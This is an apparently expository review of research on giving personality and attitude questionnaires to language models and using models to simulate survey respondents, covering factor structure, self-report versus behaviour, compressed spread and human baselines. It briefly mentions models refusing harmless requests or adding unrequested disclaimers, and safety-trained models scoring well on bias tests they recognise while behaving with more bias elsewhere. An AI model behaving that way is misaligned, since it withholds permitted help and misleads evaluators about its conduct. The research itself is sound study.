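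The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* presented it as the first scientifically validated test framework of its kind. The results show that a good model can infer a consistent character from very little information and express it on two different inventories. But they are weaker evidence that the traits are separate. Only five of the 18 models reached the required lead of 0.40. Correlations between traits that should differ had an average size of 0.39 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, calculated by subtracting the lead from the correlation for the same trait.

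The external criteria were also questionnaires, answered by the same model under the same profiles. A model that has learned that cheerful people are usually described as sociable will link the two in its answers, however it behaves outside the test. The study examined factor structure, the most direct test of whether the items form five traits, only as a side analysis.

### The missing five-factor pattern

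Sühr and colleagues tested the factor structure of the BFI-2 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model answered as 100 personas, with either each item in a new conversation or the whole test in one conversation. They also ran a version without personas, in which they fixed the answer to the first item. An exploratory analysis with five components did not reproduce the human block pattern, in which items for the same trait load together, for any model in any setting. GPT-4 only partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, and the other two did so even less.

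The confirmatory results show why a high alpha is not enough. These averages across the five traits come from the single-conversation version with personas:

| | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Llama 2's answers had a higher alpha than people's, but a single factor explained them poorly. One factor per trait explained GPT-4's answers almost as well as people's, and GPT-4 fell far behind only when the researchers added facets.

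That drop is suspicious because a model with three correlated facets includes the one-factor model as a special case, so it can hardly fit much worse. Most likely, either the facets were not allowed to correlate or the software did not find the best solution. Wang and colleagues did let the facets correlate, and with the same version of GPT-4 and similar personas, they found an average CFI of about 0.78, compared with 0.90 for people. The gap between GPT-4 and people is therefore real, but probably smaller than it appears in the table.

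Peereboom and colleagues gave the HEXACO-60, which adds honesty-humility to five traits resembling the Big Five, to 365 people in the UK and about 400 times to each of three GPT models. They used no personas and instead chose the temperature at random to vary the answers between runs. In people, the confirmatory model with the expected six factors had a mediocre fit (CFI 0.75), and in an exploratory analysis the items formed a recognisable pattern with some out of place. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so the researchers could not factor-analyse its answers. The confirmatory model gave correlations greater than 1 between factors for GPT-3.5 and had no solution for GPT-4. In the exploratory analysis of both, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, which suggests that it reflected item wording or response bias rather than a trait.

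Ordinary trait scores would have hidden much of this. The same respondents also took a test of four "dark" traits, such as sadistic cruelty. In people, honesty-humility correlated with these traits at between −0.33 and −0.57. The correlations in GPT-4 were weaker but still negative, from −0.22 to −0.24. A researcher looking only at scores might have taken them as evidence of validity. In GPT-3.5 the correlations were about +0.4, so runs that scored higher on honesty-humility also tended to score higher on the dark traits.

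### How Wang and colleagues got a phi above 0.95

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B with 1,559 people on the BFI-2 and 7,204 on the HEXACO-100. For each model, they simulated about 300 respondents with each of two kinds of prompt. "Persona" prompts contained five short sentences about a person's life. "Shape" prompts contained five adjectives for one trait at a set strength, such as "extremely friendly" and "extremely energetic".

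On the BFI-2, Wang and colleagues found a phi of at least 0.96 for every trait, model and prompt type. Sühr and colleagues reported that the block pattern was missing, even though both teams used the same version of GPT-4. Most of this apparent contradiction comes from the analysis. Sühr and colleagues let all 60 items load on all five components. Wang and colleagues first averaged the items into 15 facet scores, then assigned three facets to each trait and set all other loadings to zero, so their phi can't detect a facet that belongs to the wrong trait.

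Phi also can't fall much with only three facets. If people's loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and a model's are the same numbers in reverse order, phi is still 0.97. The study doesn't report the phi expected by chance, which would be close to 1 for loadings like these.

For GPT-3.5 with personas, the items in the trust facet mostly loaded in the wrong direction (phi = −0.84). Averaging items into facets had hidden this problem, and the five-trait model fitted this combination's answers slightly better than people's (CFI of 0.86 against 0.85). It fitted the other five combinations worse than people, with CFIs of 0.72 to 0.78.

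The clearest difference from people is that the traits overlap too much. The average absolute correlation between two BFI-2 trait scores was 0.28 in people and about 0.35 with personas, but 0.41 to 0.62 with adjectives. These larger correlations mean the simulated traits are less distinct than people's, although the paper describes them as "more distinct". In Llama 3 with adjectives, agreeableness and openness correlated 0.78, compared with 0.20 in people. An adjective prompt describes only one trait, so the model has to fill in the others, and it seems to give a person with one good quality the rest as well.

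The HEXACO-100 results were worse. The six-trait model had a CFI of 0.76 in people and 0.58 to 0.66 in five of the six simulated samples. The software found no solution for GPT-4 with personas.

### Comparing 244 models

In March 2026, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues argued in *LLMs Aren't Human* that models' answers to personality tests do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality. Their July follow-up, *Personality Without Persons?*, tested the Big Five on 244 models from 49 families, by far the largest sample of models in this research. The researchers first assessed whether the items of five inventories make sense for a language model, and found that the original items did not but that items adapted for models could.

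Even with the best inventory, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. The small differences between models support Kriegmair and Wulff's suspicion that human inventories are poor at detecting what makes a model distinctive.

Instruction tuning may explain the merging. The sample included base models and instruction-tuned versions of them, and Zierahn and colleagues found that this extra training moves scores towards the socially desirable end. As an invented example, suppose half of the models are instruction-tuned, which raises each desirable trait by 0.4 points, and that within each half the traits are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 0.08. Across the whole sample, the shift adds 0.04 to each trait's variance and to every covariance. The traits then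 correlate at 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0064), or 0.86, despite being unrelated within each half. Analysing the instruction-tuned models separately would show how much of the merging remains.

### Which respondents produced which factors?

Factors describe how respondents differ, so their meaning depends on what the researcher varied.

| Study | One respondent | Source of differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
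| Serapio-García and colleagues | One model with one profile | Biography and prompt wording | Traits agree across inventories in larger tuned models |
| Sühr and colleagues | One model with one persona, or with a fixed first answer | Persona or first answer | No five-factor pattern |
| Peereboom and colleagues | One run of a model | Random word choice and temperature | No sensible factors |
| Wang and colleagues | One model with a persona or adjectives | Persona or adjectives | Facets load as expected, but traits overlap too much |
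| Zierahn and colleagues | One model | Training and design | Four traits merge |

This almost entirely explains Peereboom and colleagues' result, because repeated runs of one model differ mainly by chance. Their result provides little evidence about whether personas or different models have the same traits as people.

When a model answers as different personas, factor analysis tests whether its answers reflect which characteristics go together in people. This is what matters for simulating respondents, and the larger models have learned a simplified version of these patterns. Their talkative personas tend to be energetic, as talkative people do, but their kind personas are hardworking and open-minded more often than kind people are.

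When the respondents are different models, the factors reflect differences in training, so we had no strong reason to expect the five traits that summarise how people differ. Zierahn and colleagues' result is the most relevant for anyone who wants to rank models by personality.

Differences between the respondents don't fully explain why the studies disagree. Sühr and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used short personas, and their results differed mostly because one team analysed items and the other facets. Sühr and colleagues also had only 100 respondents for 60 items, so chance correlations could have blurred a weak pattern. They also suggest that Serapio-García and colleagues may have got more favourable results because the 300-item IPIP-NEO works better, or because PaLM was better at playing different people.

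### A questionnaire written for models

If human traits are the wrong categories for language models, researchers can look for better ones. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about known language model behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

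Contreras ran an exploratory factor analysis on the 240 items that used an ordinary agreement scale and kept 100 of them, in five factors:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user, structuring answers and engaging with the request.
- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- **Guardedness:** being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
- **Boldness:** being original, confident and opinionated.
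- **Verbosity:** adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help.

These traits do not correspond to the Big Five. The models also took the BFI-44, and none of the 25 correlations between the two sets of traits remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The largest had an absolute value of 0.53, which is sizeable, but with 25 models and 25 correlations, one that large can arise by chance.

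The new scales are excellent by the usual standards. Alpha was at least 0.93, and phi between the factors from the first 15 runs and the last 15 was at least 0.957. But both halves contained the same 25 models, so this phi mostly shows that each model answers consistently across runs. In a harder test that left out one developer at a time, most factors remained similar, but phi for verbosity fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models. The number of factors was also partly a judgment. An automatic method suggested 19, which Contreras considered too many, and he一 chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine factors.

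The remaining 60 items, which described a situation and offered four possible reactions, had a more serious problem. They were meant to measure the same tendencies as the agreement items, but the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model that scores as cautious on the agreement items may not choose the cautious reaction to a situation.

### Do the scores predict behaviour?

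In people, broad personality traits predict specific behaviours only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, according to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). Stated intentions predict behaviour better, with a correlation of about 0.47, because they concern one particular action. A model's answers should have to predict its behaviour about as well as people's do, not perfectly.

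Jung and colleagues compared each of their three tests with a related task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to otherwise identical Black and white users. For morality, the models gave advice on realistic dilemmas, and GPT-4o rated which moral values the advice supported.

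Scores on the different tests correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47). But the correlations between test scores and behaviour were all weak or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet the letters it wrote for women emphasised warmth and generosity. Larger models often scored lower on racism than smaller ones from the same family, but showed more racial bias in their housing recommendations.

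One explanation is that models easily recognise a statement like "Women are too easily offended" as a test of sexism and have been trained to reject it, while a request for a reference letter doesn't look like such a test. The models with the most safety training could then have the best scores without writing fairer letters.

These correlations come from only 16 models, because Centaur could not do the tasks. With a sample that small, a true correlation of zero can easily produce an observed value between about −0.5 and +0.5. The results therefore can't rule out links as weak as those between traits and behaviour in people, but they do make it unsafe to use a low score as evidence that a model is unbiased.

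Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires*, kept the rating scale but replaced abstract statements with replies to real requests for help or advice. Ten models rated how closely each reply matched their own thoughts. For each model, the researchers compared the order of the Big Five traits on this test and on the BFI-44. The rank correlations averaged about 0.26 and ranged from −0.20 to 0.90, though the individual figures are very noisy because each rests on only five traits. Results from a 40-item test of values agreed much better with those from the realistic items, with an average correlation of about 0.61. Choi and colleagues suggest that values such as benevolence appear in both formats because training directly rewards them.

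### Self-reports that match the models' behaviour

Using human traits could explain the weak predictions, so Contreras repeated the comparison with the questionnaire written for models. Each of the 25 models answered 20 ordinary user requests five times. Three language models rated all 2,500 answers on the five new traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

Human and model raters agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-reports correlated only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Noisy ratings can't explain this mismatch, because people rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, and those ratings correlated −0.14 with the models' self-reports.

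Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, although its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). It may relate to something narrower, such as how much unrequested material the answers seem to contain.

The average of 0.09 is not far below the 0.20 typical of broad traits in people, but the comparison favours the models. Prediction should have been easier for them because the items were about the same behaviour that people rated, and the ratings covered many answers instead of a single action.

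The choice of raters can also make models' self-reports look more accurate than they are. Self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely significant in a single test (p = 0.04), so it needs replication. If it holds up, a researcher who uses one language model to check another's self-description could confirm traits that people don't see.

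Kocielnik and colleagues looked for conditions in which self-reports do predict behaviour. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a specific task, then gave them the task. They varied the temperature, random seed, system prompt and the approach described in the questions, and correlated self-reports with behaviour across these settings within each model, rather than between models.

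| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting confidence honestly | 0.67 | 0.53 | At most 0.07 |
| Going along with others' wrong answers | 0.47 | −0.07 | At most 0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | At most 0.07 |

When the task-specific questions and the tasks were in the same conversation, the link between models' answers and their behavior averaged 0.40, which is in the range for stated intentions in people. Much of this link probably comes from the questions themselves. If a model has just answered questions about a cautious strategy, they are still in its prompt when the game begins and can influence how it plays. When the questions and tasks were in separate conversations, the link disappeared for going along with others. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept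 a clearly positive link across the tasks as a whole.

On a test of implicit bias, the correlation was negative in both conditions (−0.59 and −0.66). When a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, its answers were more stereotyped. People sometimes show a similar pattern.

The near-zero results for the Big Five are less conclusive than they look. Changing the random seed or temperature is unlikely to make a model much more or less conscientious, and a trait that barely varies can predict almost nothing. The task-specific questions had an advantage because the approach they described changed from one setting to another.

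Personas, which should supply that missing variation, made the models' self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't make their behaviour match. Serapio-García and colleagues had more success putting trait adjectives directly in the prompt, which changed both the models' test scores and the social media posts they wrote. An instruction to be "extremely friendly" applies to both a questionnaire and a post, whereas a description of somebody's job and hobbies gives much less guidance on how that person would play a card game. Choi and colleagues found that personas produced exaggerated profiles on standard questionnaires, but not when the models responded to realistic requests.

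## Average scores, spread and the imitation of particular people

A simulation can match a group's average score, the spread of scores around that average, or each person's score. It can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. The table shows invented trait scores for six people and three simulations of them.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average | SD | Correlation with real scores | Average error |
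|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1.29 | | |
| Same score for everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | undefined | 1.00 |
| Right scores, wrong people | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.29 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Right order, half the spread | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.50 |

All three simulations get the average right. The one that gives the right scores to the wrong people reproduces the group's scores exactly, but it has the largest error. Giving everybody a 3 produces a smaller error and requires no information about anyone, so a low average error is poor evidence that a simulation reflects anything about the individuals.

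*Plausible but Not Valid* compares people's and models' answers to the item "I don't like changes". GPT-5.4-mini's average answer was 1.99, close to the 30 people's average of 2.07, but its averages for the personas had a standard deviation of only 0.07, compared with 0.83 in people. Gemini 3 Flash had a standard deviation of 0.95, slightly more than people, but its answers correlated −0.10 with those of the people it was imitating. One woman, who had said that the changes at work hardly concerned her, answered 3. Gemini answered 5 for her in 12 of 20 draws and 4 in the other eight.

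### Averages and flattering answers

People tend to describe themselves as a little more diligent and even-tempered than they are, which psychologists call social desirability bias. *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* (Salecha et al., *PNAS Nexus*, 2024) reports the same bias in models. When models were given more items at once, which makes it easier to infer that the questions are a personality test, their scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.20 human standard deviations. *The Personality Trap* (2026) takes such results as a sign that questionnaires partly measure how models present themselves, and not only stable traits.

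Newer models still tend to choose desirable answers when they answer as themselves. Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction tuning moves scores towards the desirable end, so this tendency probably doesn't depend only on recognising a test.

Models given personas can instead give less flattering answers than people do. Most of the items in the Lithuanian study describe things an employer would welcome, such as enthusiasm for work, but the models' average answer was about half a point lower than people's. The researchers had instructed the models not to adjust their answers to look good, because several models in pilot runs mostly chose the middle of the scale. The result therefore doesn't show how the models would answer without that instruction.

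*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) addresses socially desirable answers by changing the questionnaire. It collects ratings of how desirable 100 Big Five statements are on a nine-point scale, then forms 30 pairs of statements that are about equally desirable but concern different traits. The respondent indicates which statement in each pair fits better, and how strongly. If both are equally flattering, choosing one over the other does not make the respondent look better. However, such answers mainly compare traits within one respondent, so a model that prefers "organised" to "sociable" may be high or low on both.

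The average answers of simulated people can be too high or too low. Park and colleagues measured the distance between simulated and real average answers on the GSS, in human standard deviations. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given only demographic details, the typical distance was 0.31. But across the 92 items related to political ideology, the simulated averages leaned liberal by only 0.03 standard deviations overall. Checking only for political bias would have missed most of the errors, because they go in different directions and largely cancel out.

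### Less spread, fewer extremes

Spread in a questionnaire can mean how much people differ on the same item or how much one person's answers differ from item to item. *Plausible but Not Valid* found too little of both.

The median model's standard deviation across respondents was 55% of the human value on work-performance items and 47% on work-engagement items. The standard deviation of a single respondent's answers to all 68 items averaged 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for people. All 37 models were below the human figure, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest and Claude Opus 4.8 the furthest. People chose an endpoint of the scale for 27% of their answers and the midpoint for 21%, while the models chose an endpoint for about 5% and the midpoint for about 38%.

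Asking for more variety helped only partly. When the prompt told six of the models to use the full scale and vary like real people, the within-respondent standard deviation rose from 0.82 to 0.99 and the use of endpoints from 4% to 10%. However, the correlations between items became slightly less like the human ones. Adding three real people's complete answers to the prompt as examples had almost no effect on the spread.

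Some compression is simply what good prediction requires. If a persona contains limited information, the most accurate guess for a person lies closer to the average than the person's real score does. For the best possible guesses, with a correlation of *r* with the real scores, the spread is

$$\mathrm{SD}_{\text{guesses}} = r \times \mathrm{SD}_{\text{people}}$$

A simulation cannot both reproduce the spread of a group's scores and make the best guess about each member from the same information. Park and colleagues' interview simulation reached a correlation across people of *r* = 0.56 with real Big Five scores. At that correlation, the best guesses would have 56% of the human spread. Drawing each score at random from the range that fits the persona could restore the full spread, but the correlation with the real scores would then fall to *r*², or 0.31.

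### Can a classifier tell the difference?

A more general check is to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to separate real from simulated questionnaires. It gives each questionnaire a score for how simulated it looks. The usual measure of success, AUC, is the probability that a random simulated questionnaire gets a higher score than a random human one, with ties counting as half:

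$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{sim}} > s_{\text{human}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{sim}} = s_{\text{human}})$$

If two human questionnaires score 0.2 and 0.6 and two simulated ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the simulated one scores higher in three of the four human-simulated pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

*Plausible but Not Valid* trained two standard types of classifier on each model's answers and averaged their AUCs on unseen questionnaires. The median for the 37 models was 0.99 and the lowest was 0.97. Even MiniMax M3, which had the best overall score for similarity to the human data, reached 0.98.

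The classifiers mistook answers from simple statistical generators for human answers far more often than they did answers from the language models. Their AUC was only 0.52 for a multivariate normal distribution fitted to the human data, which reproduces the averages and correlations. This generator had the advantage of being fitted to the same people it was compared with. More surprisingly, the AUC was 0.68 for a generator that drew every answer independently, so that its simulated respondents had no coherent character. The language models' respondents were more coherent, but the classifiers could probably identify them by how they used the scale.

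Many small differences can together produce an AUC of 0.99. If two groups differ by *d* standard deviations on a bell-shaped score, the AUC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0.4 on one item gives an AUC of only 0.61. With 68 uncorrelated items that each differ by 0.4, the best combined score separates the groups by 0.4 × √68, or 3.3 standard deviations, and the AUC is 0.99. Real items are correlated, so this calculation is only an illustration. The test shows that researchers should not mix these simulated answers into a human dataset without flagging them, but it doesn't show which analyses the answers would distort, or by how much.

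### How well does a simulation know a person?

Park and colleagues' study is the best test of whether models can imitate particular people, because it has long interviews, survey answers and a two-week retest for the same 1,052 people. The table compares simulations that used only demographic details with those that used the interview and survey answers. It also includes Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model that the researchers trained on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions.

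| | Demographics | Interview and survey | Trained model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSS: same answer as the person | 60.4% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 79.5% |
| Big Five: correlation within each person | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Economic games: average error, on a 0–1 scale | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| GSS: distance from the human average, in SDs | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0 |
| GSS: spread relative to people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 |
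| GSS: average size of correlations between items | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| GSS: average size of correlations with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Experiments: effect size relative to people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1 |

In the first three rows, the human figures come from the retest.

The demographic simulation captured little about individuals. It was only about one percentage point more accurate than choosing the most common answer to every GSS question, which would have been right 59.3% of the time. In a subsample of 200 people, its answers matched those of a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time, but matched the real person's answers only 61% of the time. A simulation with interviews and surveys matched the no-information simulation 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time.

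Much of the demographic simulation's Big Five correlation of 0.73 comes from the pattern of traits that most people share. Its scores were off by 0.65 points on average, the same error as giving everybody the sample's average scores. With interviews and surveys, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 0.47, while people's own scores differed by 0.30 between the two rounds. The richer simulation therefore captured something about individuals, but less than the correlation of 0.86 alone suggests.

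Used separately, interviews and surveys gave almost the same Big Five correlation (0.83 and 0.82), but the average error was 0.57 with interviews and 0.49 with surveys. The interview simulation made the differences between a person's high and low traits about 10% too large and misjudged the overall level more than the survey simulation did, but neither mistake affects a correlation. The interviews also contained more detail than the model needed. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, GSS accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

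Neither source helped with the economic games. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, about the same as the simulations. The trained model did a little better by giving nearly everybody the same answer, as in the "same score for everyone" simulation.

The last row of the table covers five published experiments. Compressed spread explains part of the exaggeration, because researchers usually express an effect as a difference between averages divided by the standard deviation. If the spread is 0.70 of the human value, the same difference looks about 1.4 times as large (1/0.70). That is far short of 8.2, so the simulated people must also have reacted too strongly. In one experiment, people showed no significant effect (0.04 standard deviations), but the demographic simulation produced a significant one of 0.23. The trained model got the typical effect size right, but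 it had learned from other participants in the same experiments, so it is unclear whether it would do so in a new one.

Compression may not fade as models improve. Park and colleagues found little of it in the demographic simulations of GPT-4o, a much older model than Claude Opus 5.5.

### Correcting for people's inconsistency

Even a perfect simulation of people's stable opinions would not exactly match their recorded answers, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Random noise leaves the covariance between two variables unchanged but increases their standard deviations, which lowers the correlation. Spearman's correction for unreliability estimates what the correlation would be without that noise.

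For GSS questions with ordered options, such as "agree" to "disagree", the answers from the interview and survey simulation correlated 0.64 with people's answers. (This is a latent correlation, which treats each answer as a rough reading of a continuous opinion.) People's two rounds correlated 0.76 and two runs of the simulation correlated 0.98. The corrected value is

$$\frac{0.64}{\sqrt{0.76 \times 0.98}} = \frac{0.64}{0.863} = 0.74$$

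The highest correlation anybody could expect here is 0.86, and the simulation reached about three quarters of that, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.74. Squaring 0.74 gives 0.55, so the simulation captures a little over half of the stable differences between people. For yes/no questions, the correction raises the correlation from 0.76 to 0.82.

The correction is too large if some participants changed their minds between the two rounds, and too small if they repeated their first answers from memory. It also doesn't improve the simulated answers themselves, which still correlate 0.64 with the real ones.

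### Why simulated answers can have a higher alpha

Human inconsistency might also explain why models often have a higher alpha than people. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models the answers of 816 Chinese participants to a 20-item Big Five test and asked them to answer nine other questionnaires as each person would, on subjects such as stress, anxiety and resilience. The average alpha was 0.87 for the models and 0.75 for the people. Correlations between different scales were also larger in the models' answers than in the people's. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they were about 1.42 times as large, so a human correlation of 0.30 became roughly 0.43.

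Liu and colleagues suggest that the models act as "idealized participants", who answer without the carelessness and passing moods of real people. If so, the simulated data are in one sense better than the human data. But the models may instead be leaving out real differences between people.

Alpha can't distinguish between these readings. Suppose 25% of the variance in people's answers to an item comes from the trait, 37.5% from stable opinions about that particular item, and 37.5% from momentary noise. A generally orderly person who is always late, for example, will report the lateness every time. The items then correlate at 0.25, and ten of them have an alpha of 0.77. Without the noise, the correlation rises to 0.25 / 0.625, or 0.40, and alpha rises to 0.87. Removing the stable opinions instead gives the same correlation and alpha.

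Liu and colleagues did two further tests. They first excluded participants who had answered quickly, presumably with less attention. Among the remaining 309 people, the correlations between scales were about 1.08 times those in the full sample, which is in the predicted direction but far short of 1.42. They then added random noise to a model's answers, which reduced the exaggeration from 1.55 to 1.12. Adding noise lowers correlations regardless of why they were high, so this result is consistent with both readings.

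The reliabilities suggest that noise is not the whole explanation. If the models differed from people only in having less noise, raising alpha from 0.75 to 0.87 should multiply the correlations between scales by about 0.87 / 0.75, or 1.16. Even noise-free scales would raise them by a factor of only 1 / 0.75, or 1.33. Among the scales that Gemini had to predict, the actual factor was 1.41. The comparison is rough because these numbers are averages over quite different scales.

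Park and colleagues' data allow a similar check. The average size of the correlations between GSS items was 0.12 in people. Their retest reliability was 0.76, so removing all the noise from their answers would raise that average to about 0.12 / 0.76, or 0.16. The average was higher in both simulations, at 0.36 in the demographic simulation and 0.21 in the interview and survey simulation.

A simpler cause is that the models have so little information about each person. In Liu and colleagues' study, the model receives the same input for any two people who gave the same 20 answers, however different their lives have been. If a model predicted both stress and resilience from neuroticism alone, the two predictions would have a perfect negative correlation, although the real scores do not. Models do leave out the noise in human answers, as their nearly identical reruns show, but these numbers are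 hard to explain unless the models also leave out real differences between people.

### Putting the differences back

If models differed from people only in lacking noise, adding noise should make their answers more human. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested this in November on three US political surveys. With ordinary demographic personas, the models' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. The spread of opinion among simulated supporters of the same party was also too small. GPT-6.1-Sol had the smallest spread, at 41% of the human value, but it answered all the questions in one call, while the two open-weight models answered them separately.

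Higher temperature, invented life stories and instructions to hold mixed views all weakened the correlations, but for Qwen3.8-27B they did so largely by making the answers more random. Its test-retest reliability was only 33% to 59% of the human level. Real people who answered the same questions again after ten days switched sides on 8.1% of them, while the simulated people switched on 15% to 18%. When the researchers made the same personas answer consistently, the correlations became too strong again. This is good evidence that the simulated people lacked stable differences, which is more than a lack of random noise.

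Bang and colleagues therefore wrote such differences into the personas. Each persona has a level of interest in politics, ratings of how important six broad values are to it, and a note on where its views differ from its party's. For example, a Republican persona might be somewhat more liberal than other Republicans on climate policy. Personas with little interest in politics differ from their party more often, as political scientists have found in real voters. The researchers then make the answers more consistent and adjust them so that the totals within each party match those from a separate human sample.

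Because of that adjustment, a realistic spread of answers on each question is not evidence that the personas work. The test is whether the correlations between questions are also realistic at a human level of consistency. For Qwen, the error in the correlations was 1.65 with the new personas and 2.15 with the best alternative, while two samples of real people differed by 1.10. The new personas therefore closed about half of the gap between the best alternative and real people. Personas of similar length with made-up hobbies and routines had an error of 2.10, hardly better than the best alternative, so longer prompts don't explain the improvement.

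The method worked less well with Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1-Sol. Gemma 4's personas became too stable and switched sides on only 0.4% of questions. GPT-6.1-Sol did not provide the answer probabilities that the method needs to control consistency. After the adjustment within parties, its new personas also did worse than an alternative (2.22 against 1.91).

The departures from the party line are also random, so they make the group more realistic without making any persona more like a particular person. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, looked for real differences in people's writing. They gave 125 people's Facebook posts to GPT-4 and three small open-weight models, then had the models answer the BFI-2 as each author.

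GPT-4's openness scores were off by an average of 0.50 points, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large human sample. If openness follows a bell curve, always guessing the average would do slightly better than GPT-4, with an error of about 0.48 points, because a random draw's average error is √2 times as large. Two of the small models were off by only 0.47 points without seeing any posts.

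GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 points for the quarter of participants with the highest real openness scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest quarter. Half of the participants scored 4.25 or higher, so a model that described everybody as very open would produce much the same pattern.

Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each person's actual Big Five scores instead of their posts, so the models only had to turn a known profile into matching answers. GPT-4 did this well for extraversion and neuroticism, including for people with very high or low scores. The small models' answers still often placed people at one or both ends of the scale too close to the middle. A lack of information about a person therefore can't be the only cause of compression, at least in these older models.

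## Choosing the human comparison group

A claim that a model is "as reliable as people" is incomplete unless it specifies which people, when they answered and what procedure they followed. Human consistency varies even within one study. When Park and colleagues repeated the General Social Survey after two weeks, the most consistent political group repeated 5.2 percentage points more of its answers than the least consistent one. The corresponding gap was 3.5 points between education groups and 3.9 between income groups. Some of each gap is due to chance, because the highest and lowest groups would differ in a sample even if all groups were equally consistent. Still, a model could match one of these groups and fall short of another.

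### Where the human answers come from

One of the largest human samples in this research is the archive of 20,993 people that Meyer and colleagues took from the psychologist John Johnson. A sample this large makes the correlations between items almost free of sampling error, and makes it easy to see where a single model would fall among individuals. But Meyer and colleagues used only one set of answers per person, so their data can't show how consistently people answer when retested. They also had no control over who volunteered.

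Jung and colleagues instead paid 150 Americans $2.75 each through Prolific, a website for paid studies. No archive held answers to the reworded items, because the researchers had just written them. They had also changed three of the eight racism items to make them less specific to the United States, so published figures for the original scale would not have been exactly comparable.

Park and colleagues' design cost far more. Participants received $60 for the interview and first round and $30 for the second, plus up to $10 per round from the economic games. The recruitment firm set quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Quotas make a sample resemble the population on the chosen characteristics, but they don't make it random, and the firm missed some of its quotas. Only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, and 35.3% were Democrats,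 against 27.0%.

The 263 employees in *Plausible but Not Valid* filled in an anonymous online questionnaire for a master's thesis. Of them, 76% were women, most were under 40, and only 15 had no more than a secondary education. They are a reasonable comparison group for simulations of similar Lithuanian office workers, but a poor one for simulations of people in general.

*PICon* (2026), a method for testing whether a model stays consistent while playing a persona, uses a baseline of 63 people found by snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others they know. Most were in their twenties to forties, and Koreans were overrepresented. The researchers stopped recruiting once the average scores had stabilized. This is a sensible stopping rule, but it only suggests that more people from the same social circles would give the same averages, and people from other circles might score differently.

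| Baseline | Example | Useful for | Not enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of volunteers | 20,993 people in Meyer and colleagues | Correlations between items, placing a model among individuals | Retest reliability, national averages |
| Paid online panel | 150 people in Jung and colleagues | Testing new items or formats on people | Population norms |
| Quota sample with retest | 1,052 people in Park and colleagues | Consistency of individuals over a known interval | Longer intervals, people who dropped out |
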